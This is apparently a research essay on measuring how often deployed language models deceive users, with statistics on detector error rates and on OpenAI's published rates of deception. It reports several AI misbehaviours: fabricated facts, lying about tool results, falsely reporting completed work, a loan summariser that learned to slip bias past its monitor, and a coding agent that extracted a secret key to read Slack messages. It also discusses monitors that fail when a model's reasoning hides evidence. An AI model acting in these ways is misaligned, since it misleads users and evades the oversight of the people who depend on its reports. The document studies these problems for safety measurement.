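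An LLM judge labelled which answers were harmful, so the method estimates how often the judge would label an answer harmful. If a judge flagged every harmful answer but also one in 1,000 harmless answers, the method would estimate a true probability of 0.01% as about 0.11%.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolated from small tests to large deployments. They estimated each query's probability of producing a harmful output, fitted a line to the ten highest probabilities on a transformed scale, and extended it to predict the highest probability in a larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution.

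All this work reduces the number of outputs a model must generate to estimate how often a rare behaviour occurs. It helps most when a program can recognise the behaviour, such as producing a particular token or naming a chemical. With existing traffic, the difficulty is deciding which answers are lies.

### When the reference labels are wrong

Prediction-powered inference corrects for the detector's errors but not for those of the people who label the sample. Suppose 0.5% of answers are lies, and the labellers recognise 90% of lies but mistake 0.5% of honest answers for lies. They would label 0.95% of answers as lies, nearly twice the true share. Labelling more answers would only make the estimate of that 0.95% more precise.

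Wrong labels also distort the detector's measured error rates. The table shows two cases for the same labellers. In one, their mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. In the other, the detector also flags every honest answer they mislabel as a lie, perhaps because both mistake certain kinds of fiction for lies.

| | Correct labels | Unrelated mistakes | Shared false alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
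| Measured sensitivity | 80% | 39% | 91% |
| Measured false positive rate | 1.00% | 1.04% | 0.54% |
| Corrected prevalence | 0.50% | 0.95% | 0.95% |

When the labellers' mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, the measured sensitivity falls by half, because more than half of the answers labelled as lies are honest and the detector rarely flags them. When the mistakes overlap, the detector looks better than it is, so a high measured accuracy may mean only that the detector and the labellers make the same mistakes. The corrected prevalence is 0.95% in both cases because, when the labelled answers are a random sample of the same traffic, the correction reproduces the share of answers the labellers called lies.

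Human labels can be uncertain, as an example from OpenAI shows, though it concerns factual errors rather than lies. OpenAI used a language model with web access to find factual errors in ChatGPT's answers, and had people independently judge the same claims. The people and the model agreed on 75% of them. Where they disagreed, OpenAI found that the model tended to identify factual errors correctly more often than the people did.

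Treating the human judgements as the truth would therefore have understated the grader's accuracy. But if each claim is either right or wrong, the human or the grader is mistaken in every disagreement, so their error rates add up to at least 25%. The real total could be higher, because the disagreements don't include claims that both got wrong.

### Estimating error rates without the truth

Latent class models try to do without trusted labels. They treat the truth about each answer as a hidden class and infer it from how several imperfect judges agree and disagree. Dawid and Skene published an influential version in 1979 for clinicians who assess the same patients differently. Their method starts with a guess at each patient's true condition and uses it to estimate every clinician's error rates. It then uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats. This is expectation–maximisation again,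 but with the error rates also unknown.

Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two tests can be enough to estimate error rates and prevalences without true labels if researchers apply both tests to two populations with different prevalences. Each test must have the same error rates in both populations, and the two tests' mistakes must be independent of each other among lies and among honest statements.

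Two yes-or-no tests divide a population into four groups, whose shares add up to 100%, so they provide three independent proportions. There are five unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and the prevalence. A second population provides three more proportions and adds only one unknown, its own prevalence, so there are then six proportions and six unknowns.

| Tests | Populations | Independent proportions | Unknowns |
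|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

The last two designs provide enough data to find the unknowns, provided each test does better than chance. Without that condition, the model would fit equally well with lies and honest answers swapped.

A latent class model can give the wrong lying rate when judges share mistakes. Suppose a chatbot never lies, but 2% of its answers are fiction. Three LLM judges each flag 70% of the fiction and 1% of everything else, and their flags are otherwise independent. The model would fit these data perfectly and estimate that 2% of answers are lies and that each judge catches 70% of them. It has correctly found a hidden class that explains why the judges agree, but that class consists of fiction rather than lies. Adding more judges of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting this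 error.

Allowing for such dependence adds more unknowns than an evaluator can estimate from the data. With two tests, adding populations doesn't help, because many combinations of error rates and prevalences would fit all of them equally well. Language models trained on similar data may well make the same mistakes, and so may a person and a monitor who read the same misleading reasoning. A person who checks the record of a model's actions and a probe that reads its activations are more likely to err independently, but an evaluator would still have to argue that they do.

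The Hui–Walter design also requires the error rates to be the same in both populations. Coding sessions and ordinary chats would probably not meet this condition, because they contain different kinds of lies and different kinds of honest answers.

### Can anyone label a lie with confidence?

Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack the confidently labelled examples needed to test a detector of strategic deception. The label depends on what the model believed and intended, so better labellers would not solve this problem.

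One paper describes a model trained to summarise loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities but penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which got past the monitor. The model might have planned this deception, or it might have learned to write this way without being aware of why. The summary alone cannot show which, so researchers would need to vary the situation and see how the behaviour changes.

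Role-play creates a second ambiguity. In one test from the MASK honesty benchmark, a model plays a secret service agent who must tell the President whether documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely said they were, but it also described the agent's posture and steady gaze, as a novelist might. When researchers asked the model who would have written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. It may have been writing fiction without trying to mislead anyone.

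A prompt can also change what a model believes. After the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it usually kept claiming to be Qwen even when they pressed it. They think the prompt had changed Gemini's belief about itself. If so, its claim was false but sincere, and a labeller who compared it with what Gemini says in another conversation would wrongly call it a lie.

One way around these problems is to use the model's written reasoning to label its answers. Smith and colleagues consider this sound for current models when the reasoning openly states an intention to deceive, but any lie that the reasoning doesn't reveal gets labelled honest. Suppose 30% of lies leave no trace in the reasoning, and a chain-of-thought monitor catches 90% of the others. The monitor's measured sensitivity would be 90% instead of the true 63%, and the labels would understate the prevalence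 of lying by 30%.

Training a model to hold a known belief and lie about it does not solve the problem either, because researchers must still check that the model holds the belief. Smith and colleagues accept that detectors developed on simple cases might also work on strategic deception, but they argue that nobody could confirm this without trustworthy examples.

These arguments are strongest against claims about strategic deception. An evaluator can avoid some of them by counting only false reports of what the model did, which labellers can often check against the record of its actions. Smith and colleagues also see promise in studying models that act, because actions can contradict what a model says. This count of false reports would leave out lies about facts and opinions, and would include some reports that were false by mistake.

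Sampling real traffic also avoids the artificial scenarios that make test prompts look like fiction. Labellers can usually tell from the conversation when a user has asked for a story. But Smith and colleagues warn that apparent deception in natural settings can be even harder to label, because it has more possible explanations.

Labellers can record that uncertainty by marking some answers as unclear. If 1,000 random answers contain two clear lies and five unclear answers, the share of lies in the sample is between 0.2% and 0.7%, depending on how many of the unclear answers are lies. The evaluator would have to report both this range and the sampling error, and labelling more answers of the same kind would not narrow the range.

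## How often do deployed language models lie, on the published figures?

Nearly all the published figures on deception in ordinary use come from OpenAI, which can run detectors on its own users' conversations. For all kinds of deception together, they range from 1.6% to 7.7% of answers, depending on the model. Each is the share of answers that a detector flagged, and only the earliest came with any error rates for the detector.

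### The monitor behind the GPT-5 figures

In August 2025 OpenAI ran a chain-of-thought monitor on a large set of conversations representative of ordinary use. The monitor flagged about 4.8% of answers from o3 and 2.1% of answers from a near-final version of gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI estimated the monitor's precision at 81% and its sensitivity at 84% on an internal set of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations.

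A monitor's precision depends on how common deception is, so the 81% describes the internal set, and precision on ChatGPT traffic could be very different. If 81% of flags were correct there too and the monitor caught 84% of deceptive answers, o3's rate of deception would be 4.8% × 0.81 / 0.84, or 4.6%, and gpt-5-thinking's would be 2.0%. But for 81% of flags to be correct for both models, the monitor would have to flag 0.96% of o3's honest answers and only 0.41% of gpt-5-thinking's, which would be odd.

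The Rogan–Gladen estimator needs the false positive rate instead, which OpenAI did not publish. We can work it out from the precision and the sensitivity, but only if we know what share of the internal set was deceptive. With a precision of 81%, there are 0.19 / 0.81, or about 0.235, false flags for every correct one:

(1 − share) × false positive rate = 0.235 × share × 0.84

Dividing both sides by (1 − share) gives:

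false positive rate = 0.197 × share / (1 − share)

The last fraction is the odds of deception in the internal set. OpenAI did not report what share of that set was deceptive, and the corrected rates depend heavily on that share.

| Deceptive share of internal set | Implied false positive rate | o3, corrected | gpt-5-thinking, corrected |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 0.2% | 5.5% | 2.3% |
| 2% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 2.0% |
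| 5% | 1.0% | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 2.2% | 3.2% | −0.1% |
| 20% | 4.9% | −0.2% | −3.6% |
| 50% | 19.7% | −23% | −27% |

The estimate for gpt-5-thinking turns negative when the share is above about 9.6%, and the estimate for o3 when it is above about 19.6%.

Developers often put many positive cases in a validation set, because a random sample of traffic would contain too few to measure sensitivity. If half of this set was deceptive, the monitor flagged almost 20% of the honest conversations in it. It can't have flagged 20% of the honest answers in ordinary traffic, because it flagged only 2.1% of all gpt-5-thinking's answers there. So either less than about a tenth of the set was deceptive, or the honest conversations in it were much harder to judge than ordinary ones. In the second case, the monitor's false positive rate on the set is a poor guide to its rate in ordinary traffic, and its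 sensitivity may differ there too.

The published figures still set an upper bound. If the monitor catches 84% of deceptive answers in ordinary traffic, at most 5.7% of o3's answers and 2.5% of gpt-5-thinking's are deceptive, whatever the false positive rate. If it catches only half of them, the limits rise to 9.6% and 4.2%. The lower bound is zero in both cases, because false alarms could account for every flag.

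The simple calculation would have been sound if OpenAI had measured precision on a random sample of flags from each model's traffic, and if the sensitivity had also held on that traffic. The result would still have included some deception that OpenAI describes as relatively minor.

### Two figures for GPT-5.2

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) gives a deception rate in production traffic of 7.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 1.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The figures come from chain-of-thought monitors run on pre-release A/B tests, in which some users receive a new model while others keep the old one. The behaviors monitored for included false claims about tools, invented facts or citations, answers more confident than the reasoning behind them, and claims to be working in the background. OpenAI gave no error rates for the monitors.

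A second measurement of GPT-5.2 found a noticeably lower rate. Williams and colleagues graded about 200,000 conversations from the seven weeks after its release, using a separate grader for each kind of misbehaviour. Their rates for the eight categories that could involve deception add up to 0.95%. The share of answers with any of these problems could be lower than that, because one answer can fall into several categories.

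The two studies differ in their traffic, graders and categories, so both figures could be right. But the gap of 0.65 percentage points is large compared with a total of 1.6%, and a difference of that size between the detectors' false positive rates would be enough to produce it.

The 7.7% for GPT-5.1 may partly reflect what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. This behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that it is the most common misaligned behaviour in any of the deployments studied. It fits OpenAI's definition of deception because it misrepresents what the model did, but the answer to the user's question may still be accurate.

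### Rates on tests built to elicit deception

The figures are much higher in tests that give a model a strong opportunity to deceive. In one, OpenAI sets coding tasks that the model cannot complete, for example because it has no network access. In others, the browsing tool returns errors or the image that a question refers to is missing. An honest model should admit that it cannot do the task. The table shows the share of answers that OpenAI classed as deceptive. The last row gives the flag rates from ordinary use.

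| | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Impossible coding tasks | 47% | 17% | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Broken browsing tool | 61% | 11% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Missing image | 87% | 9% | 34.1% | 54% |
| Ordinary use | 4.8% | 2.1% | 7.7% | 1.6% |

The coding figures are about ten times the flag rate in ordinary use for o3 and eight times for gpt-5-thinking. Both sets of figures can be right, because the tests measure how often a model deceives when it faces a particular obstacle, while the rate in ordinary use also depends on how often users' requests involve such obstacles. Suppose 2% of requests are impossible, and a model answers deceptively to 17% of those and 0.1% of the rest. Its overall rate is 0.02 × 17% + 0.98 × 0.1%, or 0.44%. OpenAI has not published the share of real requests that resemble each test, so nobody outside the company can convert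 the test results into a rate for ordinary use.

The two kinds of rate can also move in opposite directions. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the flag rate in ordinary use fell by almost four-fifths, while the coding rate rose by nearly half. GPT-5.1 and gpt-5-thinking had almost the same coding rate, yet GPT-5.1's flag rate in ordinary use was more than three times as high. The last comparison is less certain because the monitors may have changed between the two publications.

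Some of the elicited deception may not be deception. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2's deception rate on the missing-image test rose partly because of prompts with strict output rules, such as an instruction to reply only with an integer. The model prioritized the format and gave a number, and its deception rate on these prompts was 88.8%. The table gives the rate for prompts with looser rules. In some coding tests where the task did not match the code provided, GPT-5.2 tried to write the whole codebase from scratch. OpenAI regards this as arguably benign because the model attempted the task in good faith rather than falsely reporting success.

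Models can also recognise most tests as tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as real use or evaluations. It classified only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of conventional tests, including tests of scheming and of cheating on tasks. A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better than usual, or might take a false claim less seriously because no real user will rely on it, so it is unclear whether tests overstate or understate how often models lie.

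OpenAI warns that the rates from its coding deception test of GPT-6 Astra are "not expected to match the true rate of misbehavior in production."

### Simulating a deployment

Deployment simulation, which Williams and colleagues introduced in June 2026, tests a new model on real conversations instead of invented prompts. The researchers pick a user's message at random from recent traffic, cut the conversation off after it, and have the new model write the next answer. Each of 20 graders checks the answer for a different kind of misbehaviour, and the share of answers each grader flags is the forecast rate for that kind. After release, the researchers run the same graders on the new model's real traffic to check the forecasts.

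The analysis covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 of these were with GPT-5.4. Because the data excludes Codex and conversations with attached files, it misses much of the long, technical work in which a model might falsely report that it has finished a task. It also covers only the Thinking models, which write out their reasoning before answering. OpenAI has acknowledged that models without readable reasoning may also deceive users, but their deception is much harder to study.

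The table shows flags per 100,000 answers. Each grader is GPT-5 Thinking with instructions for one category, and for the deceptive categories the grader is also given the model's reasoning. To make the forecasts, GPT-5.4 continued conversations that users had with GPT-5.2.

| Category | GPT-5.2 in use | GPT-5.4 forecast | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
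| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Claiming background work | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |

Fabricated facts are the category closest to the usual definition of a lie, because the model presents something as true although its reasoning indicates otherwise. Lying about tools means misstating what a tool returned or inventing a result. Concealing uncertainty fits the definition less closely, since the model may believe an answer that it states too confidently.

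The graders found each of the four most common problems in 0.2% to 0.3% of GPT-5.4's answers. The share of answers with at least one of the four is between 0.32%, if the problems overlap as much as possible, and 1.04%, if no answer has more than one.

Chance is a much smaller concern for these figures than the graders' errors. In 700,000 answers, a rate of 206.8 per 100,000 is about 1,450 flags, which gives a 95% margin of only about 5% of the rate.

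### How good were the forecasts?

OpenAI reports that the median forecast across the deployments was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For a behaviour that occurred in 10 of every 100,000 answers, the forecast would typically have been about 15 or 7 per 100,000.

The rate of lying about tools more than tripled from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly. When the rate of any behaviour changed by at least half between models, the forecasts got the direction right in 84% of cases. For categories of prohibited content, Williams and colleagues also compared these forecasts with ones from prompts chosen because they had caused problems before. The simulation's forecasts were right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for those prompts.

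The simulation did less well when compared with simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave just like GPT-5.2. Its predictions were closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but no better on average by the measure the researchers had chosen in advance. The simple assumption was hard to beat because many rates had barely changed.

The researchers registered their forecasts before release. They revised them in April 2026, after improving the simulation but before anyone on the team had looked at the real outcomes. They later found that they had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Correcting the error made the simulation look worse compared with the simple assumption.

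The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, which occurred at a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 in real use, 21 times the simulated rate of 1.7. Most of the largest errors arose because the simulated environment differed from the real one. The researchers separated the effect of these differences from the effect of changes in what users asked by having GPT-5.4 continue its own users' conversations. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

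A rate from simulated use can therefore be badly wrong even with the right model and real conversations. OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

### Could false positives explain the GPT-5.4 rates?

Most forecasts closely matched the outcomes, but the same graders produced both numbers, so the match does not show that the graders work. Suppose a model never lies about tools, and a grader wrongly flags 0.2% of its answers. The forecast and the rate measured after release would both be 200 per 100,000, even though every flag was false.

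The same problem affects the correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, that Williams and colleagues report between predicted and measured rates. If one grader raises many more false alarms than another, its category will have high predicted and measured rates, which increases the correlation.

The researchers describe the graders as validated but possibly imperfect, and give no error rates. A false positive rate of 0.2% to 0.3% in each grader could produce all four of the main GPT-5.4 figures even if no answers were deceptive. The next table corrects these figures for three possible false positive rates, assuming a sensitivity of 80%. All figures are per 100,000 answers.

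| Category | Flags | No false positives | 0.1% | 0.2% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fabricated facts | 322 | 403 | 278 | 153 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 259 | 324 | 199 | 74 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 247 | 309 | 184 | 59 |
| Lying about tools | 207 | 259 | 134 | 9 |

If a grader wrongly flagged 0.2% of honest answers, false positives would account for almost all of the reported rate of lying about tools. By the rule of three, ruling out a false positive rate that high would take about 1,500 honest answers with no false flags.

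The 2025 monitor's error rates can't be applied to the newer graders. If 5% of the monitor's internal set was deceptive, it flagged about 1% of honest answers, several times the total flag rate in any of these categories, so the newer graders must flag a much smaller share of honest answers on ChatGPT traffic.

The figures for lying about tools give some evidence that not every flag was a false alarm. The grader flagged only 65 of every 100,000 GPT-5.2 answers, so its false positive rate on that model can't have been much above 0.065%. If the rate was the same on GPT-5.4, at least 142 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 answers misstated or invented tool results. But the rate might have been higher on GPT-5.4, for instance if that model used tools more often and the grader had more honest tool reports to misjudge. For concealing uncertainty and misrepresenting work, the same reasoning gives a minimum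 of only about three per 100,000, because the two models had nearly the same flag rates.

The forecasts in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) suggest that GPT-5.5 fabricates facts, the largest category, more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI believes that its process for removing personal information from conversations may be causing false flags in this category, and may be affecting the two models differently. It does not explain how. Perhaps the process removes a detail the user supplied, which makes an answer that relies on it look invented.

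A separate monitor grades misbehaviour by OpenAI's internal coding agents from 0 to 4, where 4 is for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI reports that every level-4 flag has been a false positive, apart from those raised in artificial tests of the monitor. The monitor's precision at that level on real traffic has therefore been zero, however sensitive it is, which shows that false alarms can make up all of a monitor's flags when the behaviour it looks for is very rare.

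The true rates could also be higher than the published ones, because the graders miss deception that doesn't show in the model's reasoning. If the grader for fabricated facts had no false positives but caught only half of the real cases, the true rate would be about 645 per 100,000.

### Newer models and other companies

The GPT-5.4 figures appear to be the most recent detailed rates of deception measured in real ChatGPT use. For GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, OpenAI published a chart of rates forecast from simulated use. The forecasts were higher than for GPT-5.4 in some categories and lower in others. OpenAI warns that they probably contain meaningful bias, because simulating GPT-5.4 on its own traffic did not reproduce its real rates.

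OpenAI published some error rates for the monitor it used on GPT-5.5's simulated coding work inside the company. The monitor judged each of 21 real transcripts ten times and recognised severe misbehaviour in 97.6% of those attempts. On 63 borderline transcripts, the figure was 69%. OpenAI gave no false positive rate. The monitor flagged severe misbehaviour in only 0.01% of the simulated tasks, so one false alarm in 10,000 would account for the whole figure. The monitor also covers many kinds of misbehaviour besides deception, as do the simulated coding tasks on which OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol.

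No comparable rate for ordinary use of Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini appears to be public. Outside researchers have not produced one, mainly because companies rarely share their users' private conversations.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), who work at OpenAI, tested WildChat as a possible substitute for data from real use. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users agreed to share them in return for free access to ChatGPT models. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write new final answers for about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared how often the graders flagged these answers with how often they flagged answers in real use.

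Public data roughly predicted the flag rates for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, with an average error within a factor of about three. Individual predictions could be much further off, but 95% were within a factor of about 11. If an outside researcher measured a rate of 0.2% this way, the real flag rate could be anywhere from about 0.02% to 2%.

The method was also weakest for deception. Sheahan and Carroll found that its errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely connected with tools and long tasks as for the others. These six were fabricated facts, lying about tools, misrepresenting completed work, concealing uncertainty, calculator hacking and promising background work. Most WildChat conversations are short and use no tools, so models have few occasions in them to make false claims about their work.

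Outsiders usually cannot read a model's full reasoning either. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. That is the category where a grader most needs to compare the model's private reasoning with what it told the user.

Sheahan and Carroll also tested 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts. They asked GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag any behaviour it judged misaligned, without giving it a list of what to count. This produced a ranking of the models, but the flag rates don't measure how often the models lied, because refusals and careless mistakes could also be flagged. They also don't measure rates in ordinary use. The researchers acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models.

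The table lists the published rates for real use, excluding tests and simulations. None of these rates can be corrected to a single figure.

| Figure | Unit | Population | Detector | Published error rates | Possible correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3: 4.8%; gpt-5-thinking: 2.1% | Answers flagged for any deception | Conversations representative of ChatGPT use, 2025 | Chain-of-thought monitor | Precision 81% and sensitivity 84%, on a set of unknown mix | Upper bounds of 5.7% and 2.5%, if the sensitivity holds |
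| GPT-5.1: 7.7%; GPT-5.2: 1.6% | Share of production traffic flagged for any deception | Pre-release A/B tests, 2025 | Chain-of-thought monitors | None | None without assumed error rates |
| GPT-5.2: at most 0.95% | Final answers flagged in any of eight categories | Filtered ChatGPT traffic, December 2025 to January 2026 | GPT-5 Thinking graders that read the reasoning | None | None without assumed error rates |
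| GPT-5.4: 0.21% to 0.32% in each of four categories | Final answers flagged in that category | Filtered ChatGPT traffic, March 2026 | The same graders | None | For lying about tools, a minimum of 0.14% if the false positive rate was no higher than on GPT-5.2 |

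## Can two models be compared when neither true rate is known?

A developer deciding whether to replace one model with another may only need to know which of them lies more often. That takes less information than either true rate. Suppose a detector has the same error rates on model 1 and model 2:

flag rate of model 1 = false positive rate + J × prevalence for model 1

flag rate of model 2 = false positive rate + J × prevalence for model 2

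Subtracting one line from the other removes the false positive rate:

difference in flag rates = J × difference in prevalence

Any detector that does better than chance has a positive J, so apart from chance variation, the model with the higher flag rate lies more often. J cannot exceed one, so the true difference is at least as large as the difference in flag rates. For example, if OpenAI's 2025 monitor had the same error rates on o3 as on gpt-5-thinking, o3's true rate of deceiving users was at least 2.7 percentage points higher.

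The difference can also be measured more precisely. When lies are rare, most of the uncertainty in a single corrected rate comes from the estimated false positive rate, which cancels when one model's rate is subtracted from the other's. Suppose model 1 lies in 1% of its answers and model 2 in 0.5%, and an evaluator checks 10,000 answers from each with the 80%/99% detector. If the detector's error rates were estimated from 500 honest validation answers and 100 lies, the corrected rate for model 2 alone has a standard error of 0.58 percentage points. The corrected difference has a standard error of 0.23 points, and checking 100,000 answers from each model would reduce it to 0.08.

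### Why ratios mislead

Developers often report a ratio instead, such as "half as many flags". False positives do not cancel out in a ratio. They add about the same amount to both flag rates, which pulls the ratio towards one. In each row of the table, model 1 lies twice as often as model 2.

| True prevalence | Flag rates | Ratio of flag rates |
|---|---|---:|
| 10% and 5% | 8.90% and 4.95% | 1.80 |
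| 1% and 0.5% | 1.79% and 1.40% | 1.28 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.08% and 1.04% | 1.04 |

If the detector has the same error rates on both models, the ratio of their true lying rates is at least as far from one as the ratio of their flag rates. A model flagged half as often as its predecessor therefore lies at most half as often. The two ratios are equal only if there are no false positives, because the shared sensitivity then cancels out.

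### When the ranking reverses

All of this depends on the detector having the same error rates on both models. Write p for prevalence, F for the false positive rate and J for Youden's J, with a number for each model. If model 1 lies more often, the flags rank the models wrongly when:

F₁ + J₁p₁ < F₂ + J₂p₂

or equivalently:

F₂ − F₁ > J₁p₁ − J₂p₂

Suppose again that model 1 lies in 1% of its answers and model 2 in 0.5%, and that the detector catches 80% of lies from either. If the detector also flags 1% of model 1's honest answers and 1.5% of model 2's, it flags 1.79% of all model 1's answers and 1.89% of all model 2's, even though model 2 lies half as often.

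A difference in sensitivity has to be much larger to reverse the ranking. If the detector has a 1% false positive rate on both models and 80% sensitivity on model 2, the ranking reverses only if its sensitivity on model 1 is below about 40%. That could happen if model 1 tells subtler lies or writes down less of its reasoning.

When lies are more common, it takes a higher false positive rate to reverse the ranking. If the two models lied in 10% and 5% of their answers, the false positive rate on model 2 would have to be above 5.2%. Sensitivity on model 1 would still only have to fall by about half, because the fall needed depends mainly on the ratio of the two lying rates.

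### One validation set for two models

Labelling a new validation set for every model is expensive, so evaluators may want to measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them. Reusing them assumes that the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is right, not on which model wrote it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested what happens when that assumption fails.

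Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Two larger models then read the reasoning behind each answer, with the final letter removed, and judged whether it led to the correct choice. The answer key showed whether each answer was actually correct. Fiedler set aside a third of the questions for validation, measured each judge's error rates on Qwen's answers to those questions, and used those rates to correct both models' scores on the rest.

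The table shows the results for biology, as Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals for the corrected estimates.

| Estimate | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---:|---:|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw judgements | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
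| PPI++, labels from both models | +14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | +13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

Gemma was the more accurate model, but Qwen scored higher in the raw judgements. Correcting both models with the same error rates multiplied Qwen's apparent lead by 2.6 with Mistral Large as the judge and by 1.9 with Gemma 4 31B. In the validation set, Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. For this judge, the correction divided the raw difference of −12.7 points by Qwen's J of 0.38, which gives about −33 points. Shared error rates only rescale the raw difference, so they cannot correct a wrong ranking.

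Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the intervals were too wide to be useful. PPI++ ranked the two models correctly with no more labels than the shared correction. It still overstated Gemma's lead, and one of its two intervals did not contain the true value.

Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference with an interval. In biology, J was 0.29 to 0.35 lower for Gemma and neither interval came close to zero, which was a clear warning against sharing error rates. In maths, both intervals included zero, yet the shared correction still put Qwen ahead by 8.9 and 5.7 points, with intervals that excluded a tie. The true difference was 0.3 points in Gemma's favour. Fiedler therefore treats an interval that includes zero as necessary but not sufficient for sharing error rates.

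When lies are rare, comparing J is an even weaker check. A detector with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity on one model, and 80.5% sensitivity and 98.5% specificity on another, has a J of 0.79 on both. But its false positive rates differ by half a percentage point, which was enough to reverse the ranking in the example above. Evaluators should therefore compare the false positive rates directly.

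The judges in this study were weak, and the models answered about three-quarters of the maths and biology questions correctly, so we can infer little about lie detection from the size of these errors, but errors could arise in the same way with any detector.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI compared flag rates in September 2026 when it reported that GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. It used deployment simulation to run both models on the same 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' use of Codex, and a monitor graded the results for severity. Because the tasks were the same, a change in what users asked for cannot explain the difference in flags.

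| Severity of flag | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---:|---:|
| 3 or above | 34 tasks (0.063%) | 73 tasks (0.135%) |
| 1 or 2 | 13.62% | 19.46% |

These rates cover all 11 of the monitor's categories of misaligned behaviour, and deception is only one of them, so they are not rates of lying. In one severe case, Astra was investigating duplicate notifications when it extracted a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages. Milder flags more often concern what a model says, such as claiming more success than it had.

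Chance is unlikely to explain why the severe flags split so unevenly between Astra and Sol. If both models were equally likely to be flagged, 107 flags would split this unevenly less than once in 1,000 times. If the monitor had the same error rates on both models, Astra's true rate of severe misbehaviour would be at most about 47% of Sol's.

But a less sensitive monitor could produce the same result. If false positives were negligible, the flag rate would equal the sensitivity multiplied by the true rate. Severe flags would then drop by the same amount with no change in behaviour if sensitivity fell to 34/73, or 47%, of its former level. For example, the monitor might catch 80% of Sol's severe cases and 37% of Astra's. For the milder flags, sensitivity would need to fall only to 70% of its former level.

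If some of the flags were false, the sensitivity would have to fall further. If each model had 20 false flags, Astra would have 14 real ones left and Sol would have 53, so the sensitivity would have to drop to 26% of its former level.

More false alarms on Sol could also explain the gap. Only 39 extra ones would be enough, or about one in every 1,400 tasks. In a separate test with impossible coding tasks, OpenAI found that a monitor wrongly flagged some runs because Sol's reasoning contained suspicious steps, such as hacks that it later undid.

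### Did the monitor miss more of Astra's misbehaviour?

The main reason to suspect that sensitivity fell is that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor. OpenAI found that it was shorter than Sol's and often left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needs. In the impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe a forbidden workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol more openly described bypassing the constraint.

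How much this matters depends on what the monitor had access to. OpenAI says that misalignment in the simulation was judged from the chain of thought, but elsewhere says that its production monitor also reads the model's actions and their results. A monitor with access to actions can detect a deleted file or a stolen key even if the reasoning is blank. In OpenAI's tests, monitors given only actions and outputs did better on Astra than on Sol, which is evidence against a large fall in sensitivity.

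That evidence is weaker than it appears. OpenAI attributes part of the improvement to the monitor's mistakes on Sol's transcripts rather than to Astra being easier to read. Monitors that saw both reasoning and actions, as the production monitor does, did worse on Astra at most output lengths. The published score combines sensitivity and specificity, so it does not show whether sensitivity fell by about half.

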